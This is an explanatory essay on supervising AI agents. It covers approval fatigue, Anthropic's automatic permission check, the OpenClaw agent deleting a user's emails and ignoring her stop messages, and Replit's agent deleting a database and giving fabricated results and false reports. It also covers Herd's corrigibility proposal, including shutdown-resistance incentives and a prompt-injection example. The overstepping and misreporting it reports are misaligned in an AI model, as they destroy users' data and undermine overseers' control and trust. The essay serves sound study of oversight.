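Asking people less often didn't make them stricter. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. The group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% overall. A model that spots a problem therefore only partly protects users if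 it leaves the decision to them.

In the off-switch game, a robot waits because it can learn from the owner's answer. Inattention on the scale found in Anthropic's test would undermine that reason. In the earlier example, the heap of papers had a 60% chance of being rubbish, and waiting was worth 4.6 with an owner who erred one time in ten. With an owner who approves 97% of harmless requests and 86% of harmful ones, waiting is worth about -1.1, so the robot would do better to leave the heap alone than to ask.

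### An automatic check in place of most requests

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and later versions of Claude Code extended it to every plan. In the design that Anthropic described in March, what happens depends on the action:

| Action | Response |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | goes ahead |
| Editing files inside the project | goes ahead, since the user can review and undo the edit |
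| Running other commands, using the network or changing files elsewhere | the second model decides, unless the user has a specific rule for it |

The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It first gives a quick yes or no that errs towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it reasons more carefully. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, this second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%.

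After a block, the agent learns the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Repeated blocks are a better reason to interrupt someone than the mere fact that the agent is about to act.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, a model graded the harm, and the comparison doesn't show how often each mode leads to a flag.

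According to the documentation, the new default also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. This reduces interruptions, but it also removes a chance to clarify a vague instruction before the check has to interpret it. The documentation warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

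### When a vague request passes for consent

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a piece of software, which can be stored on the user's own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

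The check should block this, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Under its rules, the user's requests are authorised, but anything the agent chose by itself needs the user's agreement. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In another case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. The check stopped it because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

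In March 2026, Anthropic tested the second model on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and it let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change awaiting review), which the model accepted as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases it relied on a single earlier approval of something similar.

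Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions and found no fix that did more good than harm. The problem is difficult because a general request authorises many steps that nobody names. Someone who says "clean up old branches" has agreed to some deletion, and the check has to determine how much. Requiring users to name every drastic act would bring back many of the approval requests that wore them out.

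The 17% and the later 11% come from different sets of commands, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the check improved. Anthropic's staff had refused some of the 52 actions, so people can catch actions that the check misses. The company accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It is a clear improvement for the many users who had turned approval requests off.

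Access can also be broader than consent. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't call for. The scope of a refusal can be unclear as well. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by a different route, and they couldn't tell whether the new route respected their refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish "you may not read my password file" from "don't attempt anything that needs my password".

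They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve actions when they are tired or facing a deadline. The letter-sorting robot in the obedience model would make this mistake if it learned from confirmations, because it would count fifty absent-minded clicks as fifty pieces of evidence about what its owner wants.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

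Approving actions is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. New users auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. People with about ten sessions interrupted roughly 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. It therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

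The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These were the commonest reasons for each:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
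| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and the study didn't measure whether the answers changed anything.

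The finding about experience has other possible explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who found the agent troublesome may have quit before becoming experienced. Most of the listed interruptions also concern the direction or speed of the work. They show that users check whether the agent is doing the job, but not that users would catch a destructive command, which takes effect before anyone can interrupt it.

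### The case for repairing human oversight

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face and two colleagues object to how developers are building such agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly watch a machine work lose practice at the task and lose track of what is happening, so they are least able to step in when it matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and her colleagues think the approval requests failed because developers designed them around the agent's needs and relied on the user to stay vigilant.

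They also describe a danger that better checks would not remove. Companies often use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less watchful. They predict this but don't show it happening in a particular product.

Their remedies aim to keep the person capable of judging:

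- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and presents all the changes together for review.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output, and give people who miss them a break or more training.
- People regularly do the task without AI, take turns at supervising, and don't face targets that reward quick approval.

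Mitchell and colleagues reject the reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also disagree with those who expect better explanations to solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations and may trust the agent more just because it offers one.

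The survey by Wu and colleagues supports part of their case. Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't add more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. But most of the proposed remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents. Some would also be hard to sustain, since early evidence suggests users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

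Both sides agree that approving every step doesn't work, and their proposals are partly compatible. An automatic check can handle routine actions, while people review a few larger decisions under better conditions. The check can't replace human review entirely, because only the user has some of the information it needs. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply information the user never gave. In the branches example, only the user could say which copies they meant.

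### What a household robot can borrow

A household robot can ask its owner to approve a plan ("I'll throw out the boxes and the old papers and leave the fruit") and then ask again before any step the owner couldn't reverse. The second request should describe what the step will do, because "Place object 14 in bin" would mean as little to most owners as a delete command does to someone who has never programmed.

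Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Since most Cowork users can't judge commands, the company relied on fixed boundaries, and the agent can reach only the folders the user has chosen to share. A similar boundary in Claude Code had already cut confirmation requests by 84%. A household robot could be allowed to put papers only in a box that stays in the house until the owner empties it. It could then clear the table without asking, and the owner could still get the passport back if the robot put it in the box by mistake.

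A second model could also compare each action with what the owner said. "Tidy the kitchen" covers moving the papers but arguably not throwing them out. If the owner has asked the robot to throw them out, though, a model given only the instruction and the proposed action won't detect the passport among them.

The habit of watching and interrupting transfers least well to household robots. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. The automatic check lets file edits through partly for that reason. Few household chores have these safeguards, and an owner who has gone to work can't interrupt the robot.

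Planted errors might be worth trying at home. A robot could occasionally ask permission for something plainly wrong, such as putting the house keys in the rubbish, which it would not do even if the owner agreed. If the owner says yes, the robot can't rely on that owner's approvals for the moment and should put off anything irreversible. The owner would need to agree to such tests beforehand, and too many would add to the fatigue they are meant to detect.

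## The deleted inbox: how an instruction to confirm first was lost

Claude Code's model can't skip approval requests, though people may barely read them. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails that its user had told it not to touch without her approval. Her instruction was only a sentence in their conversation, with no required approval step to enforce it.

The user was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. It takes instructions by chat message and can run commands on that computer, including ones that manage email.

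### From a test inbox to the real one

Yue had tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and it had worked well, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was archiving old email from some other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

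The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. One command included the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended its processes.

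Reports differ on how many emails were deleted. Windows Central says hundreds, while Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way That AI Can Just Delete Your Stuff* says the entire inbox. The command in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

### How a summary can drop a rule

A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the user's instructions, everything the agent has read and the results of its commands. When the window is nearly full, the software has a model summarise the older text, a step called context compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. A few hundred emails can trigger compaction, which may never happen with a small test inbox.

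In tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries reduced 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 550 on average. A summary mostly keeps what the agent needs to continue its task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rules disappear for this reason, because an agent can continue without them, though not correctly. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary left out 6% of the features users had asked for but 37% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can rediscover a feature from its own files, but an instruction to leave something alone may not be written down anywhere outside the conversation.

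Wang and colleagues also recreated Yue's task with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent was to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which never came. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 afterwards. One summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, so the agent deleted ten when the simulated user said to continue.

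The published counts show how much the missing rule mattered:

| | Sessions | Agent deleted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Summary dropped the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

These sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so the percentages are rough. But Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found much the same in tests of seven models on other tasks. No agent broke a rule it could still see in full, but after one compaction, agents broke 30% of the rules. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing someone's social security number. An instruction to wait for approval before deleting old newsletters is closer to a spending limit.

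A household robot with a language-model planner would face the same problem, because its software adds a result to the planner's text after every step. If an owner says at breakfast, "Don't throw out any papers until I've looked at them", by afternoon that text may still include the task of tidying the kitchen but not the instruction about the papers.

### How much is known about the cause

Compaction is Yue's own explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her and describes the event as having "reportedly" happened. She also wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed some, but she hadn't worked that out.

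However, Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged remembering the approval rule and violating it, which suggests the rule was not lost. This is weak evidence, because a model asked about a rule can easily agree that it already knew it. The agent might also have looked the rule up later, since the full conversation stays on disk after the model stops seeing it, according to *Compaction* in OpenClaw's documentation.

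The experiments make Yue's explanation plausible, and I think compaction was probably at least part of the cause. But the 8% in the table means an agent can also break a rule that is still in its summary, so better summaries would not have been enough to protect her inbox.

### A rule that the agent cannot forget

The obvious repair, putting the rule back after each compaction, eliminated the violations in Chen's main tests. In the recreated inbox, though, it only reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and issued the delete command at the same time.

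Yue's agent told her afterwards that it had saved the approval requirement in its memory as a hard rule. That may help, depending on how the software treats memory. Chen found that after compaction, violations rose by 45 points when the rule was a memory entry and by 50 when it was a user's instruction. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software didn't compact. OpenClaw now carries a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions, but it warns that older details and pending requests can still drop out.

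An enforced gate is a check built into the software around the model, which the model can't skip or forget. Suppose that Yue's gate had let the agent search and read email but held any command to archive, delete or send it. The first deletion would have gone like this:

1. The agent issues the command to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on its list to keep.
2. The gate recognises a deletion and looks for an approval that covers it. There is none, so the command never reaches the email service.
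3. The gate works out which emails the command would affect and asks Yue, "Move these 312 emails to the trash?", with the list attached.
4. Yue was expecting suggestions, so she says no. If she doesn't see the request, the emails stay where they are.
5. The agent learns that the command was refused. If it tries again in different words, the gate holds that command too.

The result would have been the same even if the agent had lost her entire instruction. But the approval has to come through a channel the agent can't write to. Otherwise, an agent could approve its own request, much as one did in the recreated inbox. The approval should also cover only the emails on the list, so that the agent can't reuse it for the next batch. A single request for 312 emails is better than 312 requests, which few people would read.

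The agent must also have no other route to the mailbox. That is hard to ensure when it can run any command on a computer, including scripts that hide a deletion. OpenClaw already had an approval system for commands, though the screenshot suggests it wasn't holding these for approval. The release notes for a version published within about two days of Yue's post (OpenClaw (2026)) list fixes for cases where the text shown for approval could differ from the command that would run.

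Yue wanted the agent only to make suggestions, which requires only reading the inbox. A simpler safeguard would have been to give it read-only access, and she would never have received a request for approval. The equivalent for a household robot might be a bin with a lid that only the owner can unlock.

### A stop button outside the model

Yue's messages telling the model to stop went into the same chat as her other instructions. Her posts don't show whether the model read those messages and carried on, or whether the software held them until the model had finished. Either way, the messages had no priority over the running task.

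OpenClaw's software did recognise some phrases as commands to abort, without leaving the decision to the model. The new version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of Yue's messages, although the release notes don't mention her. It also accepts "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". But the phrase has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still reach the model as ordinary text, and users shouldn't have to guess the right wording while their emails are being deleted.

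A stop button avoids this problem if it works through a separate program. That program should end any running commands as well as the model's turn, because a script that deletes emails in a loop can continue without the model. It should also remove the agent's access to the mailbox. Yue stopped the commands by ending the processes on the Mac mini, but only because she was close enough to run to it.

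A stop control outside the model, like Carey's separate shutdown module, works even if the agent has no reason to allow shutdown. On a robot, this control should end the task and stop the arm while keeping the gripper closed.

### Why weeks of success proved so little

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. If that inbox never triggered compaction, she had tested the agent only in conditions where it was already reliable, and another month of testing there would have made her more confident without making the real inbox any safer. The agent in the recreated inbox also behaved perfectly until compaction.

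Even a trial that includes one compaction may not be enough. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating and checked which ones each summary still contained. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two by the tenth, because each new summary builds on the last. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.5 of the three rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.7. Both models are now several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

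A safer approach is to test on the real inbox from the start but to widen the agent's permissions in stages, beginning with actions that are easy to undo:

| Stage | What the agent may do without asking | How the user can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the whole inbox and suggest changes | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Label and archive emails | Move them back |
| 3 | Move a limited number a day to the trash | Restore them before the trash empties |
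| Never | Delete permanently or send | Usually impossible |

In the first stage, the agent can't do any harm when compaction happens. If it tries to delete something, the gate blocks and records the command, so the user learns about the problem without losing an email. The daily limit in the third stage matters because a user can easily restore five emails but would have trouble finding the important ones among several hundred.

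### Replit's database and the code freeze

A similar failure had happened seven months earlier, in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. He had spent nine days on the app, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and its database held business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

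During the freeze, the agent deleted the live production database. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that it reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data. The agent then wrongly told him that it could not restore the database. Lemkin recovered the data, and Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

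Lemkin had repeated the instruction, so the agent is less likely to have simply lost it. An enforced gate would have helped whether the agent forgot the rule or disregarded it. The agent later said it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own mistake is no more reliable here than it was in Yue's case.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes:

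- The platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent's mistakes during development would affect only the development copy.
- A planning-only mode would let users discuss changes with the agent while it had no means of making them.
- Replit would improve the system for restoring earlier versions.
- A code freeze would actually hold, as Tom's Hardware puts it.

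The first two changes prevent the agent from doing the damage instead of telling it not to. Planning-only mode is also close to what Yue had told the agent to do, which was to suggest actions without taking them.

Better restoration helps only if the user tries it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. So if a household robot reports that the passport went out with the rubbish, its owner should still check the bin.

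## "Do what I mean and check" as the goal of an advanced AI

Yue's instruction to check first was separate from her agent's task. A proposal called "do what I mean and check" would make checking part of an advanced AI's goal. The first half of the name comes from a program written around 1970 that corrected programmers' typing errors.

### The original "Do What I Mean"

Warren Teitelman wrote Do What I Mean, or DWIM, for users of the programming language Lisp. Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968, but Teitelman, in *History of Interlisp*, dates it to 1970. He recalls his annoyance when a compiler for another language identified the word he had misspelled but wouldn't compile his program. Later, while using a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters, he realised that any competent Lisp programmer watching him could have fixed his errors without knowing what the program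 was for.

DWIM worked in five steps:

1. When Lisp came to a name it had no definition for, it called DWIM instead of stopping with an error.
2. DWIM compared the name with a list of names that would make sense there, allowing for common slips such as doubled or swapped letters.
3. If the best match was very close, DWIM used it, printed a note and let the program continue.
4. If the match was less close, DWIM asked the user to approve it.
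5. If the user didn't reply in time, DWIM chose yes or no according to how close the match was.

According to the Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter, users could choose a "trusting" mode or a "cautious" one, which asked before making corrections. Cautious was the default, but silence counted as approval for most corrections. In either mode, DWIM usually corrected errors in commands typed for immediate execution without asking.

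The manual argues that a wrong correction did no harm, because the user would have had to fix the error anyway and could undo the change. The one exception it allows is a correction that started destroying information before the user could interrupt. It adds, "We have not yet had such an incident occur."

Such an incident did occur at the research centre Xerox PARC, according to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the program that ran typed commands there. A colleague typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There weren't any, so DWIM displayed a message saying it would treat the command as `delete *`, which deletes everything, and started doing so. The colleague forced the machine to stop after losing about half a dozen files. Programmers have retold the story for decades, so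 the details may not be exact.

This was a good guess as a spelling correction, since the two commands differ by one character. But DWIM compared only the commands' spelling, not their effects, and it announced the change without waiting for a reply. DWIM did take effects into account when it repaired certain misplaced brackets. It then had to rerun part of the program, and it asked first unless that part contained only operations known to be safe to repeat. A similar list for typed commands would have saved the files.

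### Herd's proposal

In 2024 Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "do what I mean and check" as the central goal of the first artificial general intelligence. By this he means a system that understands itself and its situation, pursues goals and keeps learning on its own. It would try to carry out its owner's instructions as the owner meant them, and would check with the owner before any major step. (Herd calls the owner the "principal".)

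Herd's system would aim to do what its owner intends. It would learn what people usually mean by their words in much the way language models already do, and its designers would make acting on that meaning its goal. Herd contrasts this with giving a system human values and letting it act on them. It also differs from the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns its owner's preferences and tries to satisfy them.

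Herd compares the system to a good employee. When asked for a report for the first time, the employee confirms which report they will prepare, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. When told to increase sales of one product, they don't take customers from another of the company's products. Even if they are sure the boss badly needs a holiday, they don't arrange a month's cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike someone else making that decision.

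The employee also avoids anything that would make later instructions hard to follow. If told to set up a European division, they don't commit the whole budget before the boss has seen the plan, or switch off their phone to stop the boss from changing the plan. Herd's system would likewise take into account what its owner has said, is saying and may say later.

The robot has to check consequences as well as meaning, or it would miss the forgotten passport. Herd suggests that the system should also predict the likely results of a major request before carrying it out. A robot that did this might say that the heap probably contains documents the owner can't easily replace, and offer to look through it first.

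### Why one person's meaning may be an easier target

Nobody has specified what is good for everyone precisely enough to hand over to a powerful machine. Herd's approach postpones that problem. People would decide what they want step by step, with the system's help, and could perhaps use that system later to work out how to build another that acts on human values directly.

Language models are already fairly good at understanding instructions. Herd estimated in 2024 that they grasped what people meant more than 90% of the time. Without checking, that accuracy is far too low, because a system that understood 90% of instructions would have only a 35% chance of understanding ten major ones in a row. If its checks caught nine out of ten misunderstandings, the chance would rise to about 90%.

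Conversation also lets people repair a system that isn't quite right. If it follows instructions at least partly, its owner can tell it to describe its goals honestly, point out where they differ from what the owner intended, and help correct them. Herd therefore expects a roughly successful first attempt to improve over time. This requires the system to become more capable slowly, over months or years, so that people can find its faults while they can still shut it down and rebuild it.

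Herd's system would treat shutdown as another instruction. It would stop because its owner said so, and that reason would remain even if it knew the owner's preferences perfectly. In the off-switch game, the robot's reason to wait for its owner's decision weakens as it becomes surer what the owner wants.

Herd also expects companies to try this approach whether or not it is the best one. They already train models to follow instructions, customers pay for systems that do what they ask, and the people in charge would rather keep control than hand it to a machine with its own idea of what is good. This makes the idea worth studying but doesn't show that it is safe. Herd thinks pausing development would probably be wiser.

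### Three versions of corrigibility

A system is corrigible, in the original, narrow sense, if it doesn't resist when the people in charge try to switch it off or change it. Herd's system would be corrigible if its goal worked as intended.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, uses the word "corrigible" more broadly. In his sense, a corrigible system actively helps people stay informed, notice its mistakes and remain in control. Suppose a household robot's camera has begun to misread labels. Christiano's corrigible robot would tell its owner without being asked. Herd's robot would do so if the owner had given it a standing instruction to report faults.

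Herd leaves out a general wish to help because a system with that wish would have to decide what counts as help. The drawback is that the owner has to think of the right standing instructions. Herd suggests that with good enough instructions, the two goals might be nearly identical.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, would make corrigibility the system's only goal. The system would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and focus on keeping people able to find and fix its flaws. Obedience would matter only as part of that. In 2025 Herd wrote that this is probably a better target than his own, because no other goal would compete with accepting correction. But companies would have to change what they train for, and Herd doubts that alignment researchers will have much say in that.

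### Understanding an instruction without following it

A system can correctly identify what its owner means and still do something else. The robot models in *ROBOTVALUES* could often name the value behind an action but seldom chose the action that matched their owner's priority, a failure that better understanding of language would not fix.

Herd accepts that designers have to connect the system's understanding to its goals. He would rather do this by selecting something the system has already learned, such as its concept of what a person meant, than by rewarding behaviour that looks obedient. Reward can teach a system to seem obedient while it is being watched. Herd's alternative is also unproven at this scale.

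Herd's other reply is that every proposed goal faces the same problem, and that this one at least lets the system help with it. That help is useful only if instructions to be honest have some effect. If the system is deceiving its owner from the start, it will also give deceptive answers about its goals. Designers would then need to detect the deception by examining the system's internal workings, and Herd doubts that research on this will be ready in time.

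The connection could also break after the first version. If the designers replaced the language model at the core of the system with a more capable design, they would have to establish again that the new design followed instructions. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to skip that step.

### Finishing the task or accepting the next instruction

In 2025 Herd published a list of problems with his own proposal, including one that undermines the argument about shutdown. Developers mostly train models to carry out the latest instruction. A capable system whose only goal was to do this would have a reason to prevent interruptions, because a new instruction or a shutdown would leave the current task unfinished.

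Herd's first repair is to make the system care most about following the next instruction, with the current task in second place. But a system that has shut down can't follow any more instructions, so it would now have a reason to stay on. He therefore adds another layer, which puts shutting down on request above everything else. For a robot that is clearing the kitchen table, the three arrangements work out like this:

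| What the robot puts first | Owner says, "Leave the papers after all" | Owner tells it to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Its current task | has a reason to carry on | has a reason to resist |
| Following the next instruction | leaves the papers | has a reason to resist |
| Shutting down if told, then the next instruction, then the current task | leaves the papers | shuts down |

Herd admits that the ranked list feels like a clumsy hack, though he notes that language models can already handle several priorities fairly well. The list resembles the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues would give to a shutdown instruction, but Herd's version might only be text placed before every task. Yue's agent seems to have lost text of that kind. The top rule also needs careful wording, because a system that valued shutting down in itself might provoke its owner into giving the instruction.

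Any of these goals could be dangerous if a very capable system took it to an extreme. To be sure of carrying out every future instruction, the system might try to gain as much power as possible, or steer its owner towards instructions that are easy to carry out. Herd's answer again depends on slow progress, because the owner would ask how the system understands "follow my instructions" while it was still too weak to act on a bad interpretation. Herd concedes that these risks might rule the approach out if the system's abilities grew suddenly.

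### Unfamiliar situations and accumulated habits

A rough understanding of what people mean may be good enough for office work but fail when a system starts doing things no person has done before. The system would have few examples to learn from, and its owner might not have meant anything definite. A government that told such a system to "make the country safe" would probably not have considered most of the methods the system might come up with.

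Herd would handle this by having the system ask questions, predict what a plan would do and carry out an internal review before each major action. These measures work only if the system recognises when a situation is unfamiliar. A system that is confidently wrong about what its owner means, as GPT models using KnowNo often were on AmbiK's kitchen tasks, would not ask the question that could correct it. It is therefore safer to decide when to check based on the size and permanence of an action's effects, however confident the system is.

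Experience can also change how a system interprets its instructions. Suppose a household robot concludes, after a month of easy approvals, that "tidy up" includes throwing away old papers, and saves that conclusion in its memory. Nobody has retrained it, but it now behaves as if it had a different goal. Herd thinks a system trained only to follow instructions would probably come to follow them more consistently as it reflected on its goals.

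Real systems have several goals, because developers train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd finds it much harder to predict what such a system would become once it could reason about conflicts between its goals and remember its conclusions.

### The pressure to stop checking

Every check takes time, and a system that works much faster than people could spend most of its time waiting for them. Companies could make their products faster by removing the checks. Claude Code's move away from manual approval shows this pressure to remove checks at a small scale.

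Herd replies that the owner doesn't need to check everything. Internal reviews use computing time rather than the owner's time, and as the system becomes more capable, the owner can move from approving steps to approving broad plans. He also points out that companies want a system that does what they meant, so they have a selfish reason to keep some checks. That reason is strongest for mistakes that would hurt the company itself, weaker for harm to other people, and weaker still when a competitor is a few months ahead.

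A check is also of little use to an owner who doesn't want to hear the answer. In a discussion of the proposal, one critic argued that telling a system to be truthful won't make up for its owner's lack of wisdom. For some questions, such as which politician to support or whether a safety method will keep working, no quick test shows who is right. The system can then tell its owner what they want to hear, and may even count it as true. Herd hopes that people in charge of such an important system will take more care than usual and ask it for advice, but an owner who ignores warnings from human advisers may well ignore the system's too.

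### Bad owners and impostors

An obedient system serves a cruel or foolish owner as well as it serves a good one. If the owner means for the robot to throw out the lodger's passport, a robot that checks first will still do it once the owner confirms the order. Herd considers this one of the largest problems with his proposal. He thinks it quite likely that researchers will succeed in building obedient systems and that people will then misuse them.

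Herd's main remedy is to keep the number of such systems, and of people who control them, very small. He expects governments to take control before the systems become powerful enough to seize it, and cites US-Russian cooperation to slow the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent for an agreement with China. Limiting the numbers would leave fewer possible bad owners but give each of them more power. Herd acknowledges that vicious people seem to reach leadership positions disproportionately often.

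Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. Another critic called this a reflex that won't keep up with the growing variety of ways to cause harm. The critic would have the system weigh how each request would affect other people, which requires it to understand human values well and tend to act on them. The system could also report a worrying request to the company that runs it, which would review the account automatically and pass the worst cases to a person.

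Herd agreed about reporting and accepted that developers might end up with a mixture of obedience and values. But he expects them to put obedience first, since a system that prioritizes its own moral judgement may refuse to be corrected. The two sides worry about different failures, because a system that always obeys is more dangerous with a bad owner but less dangerous if its own values are slightly wrong. A sensible compromise for a household robot is to let the owner stop it at any time but have it refuse orders to harm someone else, as refusing doesn't make it any harder to switch off.

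The system also has to identify its owner. Herd leaves open what it should do if the owner dies, if a group in charge gives conflicting orders, or if someone imitates the owner's voice. He is more worried about jailbreaks, messages written to get around a model's training. In 2025 he judged that skilled users could jailbreak every current language model, and warned that stronger training to follow instructions could make a system more likely to obey anyone. Using a second model to flag suspicious messages and limiting who can talk to the system would help, but he expects neither to be perfect.

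"Do what I mean" is a safe goal only if the system keeps track of whose wishes it is meant to follow, because instructions can also reach it through the material it works on. In Anthropic's example of this attack, called prompt injection, an agent searching a user's inbox finds an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A household robot could encounter the same attack on a printed label ("Robot: leave the back door open").

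Some people object that building a mind that wants only to serve sounds like slavery. Herd answers that an enslaved person has their own goals and obeys under threat, while this system would have no goal except to serve. He admits that he is uncomfortable with this argument, since the designers would have chosen that goal for the system, and he expects the first such systems to have a serious claim to moral consideration.

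### What developers have adopted

No major developer has made "do what I mean and check" a model's only goal, but parts of it appear in how companies train and govern their models. Anthropic creates ambiguous scenarios to train its model Claude, and reinforces pausing instead of making an assumption. It also trains Claude with a constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

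The hard part is teaching the model which gaps to fill by itself. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit or what other rules might apply, but it could check the expense policy on the company's shared drive, so it asks whether to look there before trying again. Only the user can decide questions of preference, such as whether to claim the full amount and explain the excess.

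Anthropic cites Claude's asking more questions on harder tasks as evidence that the training works. But the company does not compare Claude with a model that lacked this training, so the extra questions could have another cause. Anthropic also notes that no rigorous standard test exists for how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty.

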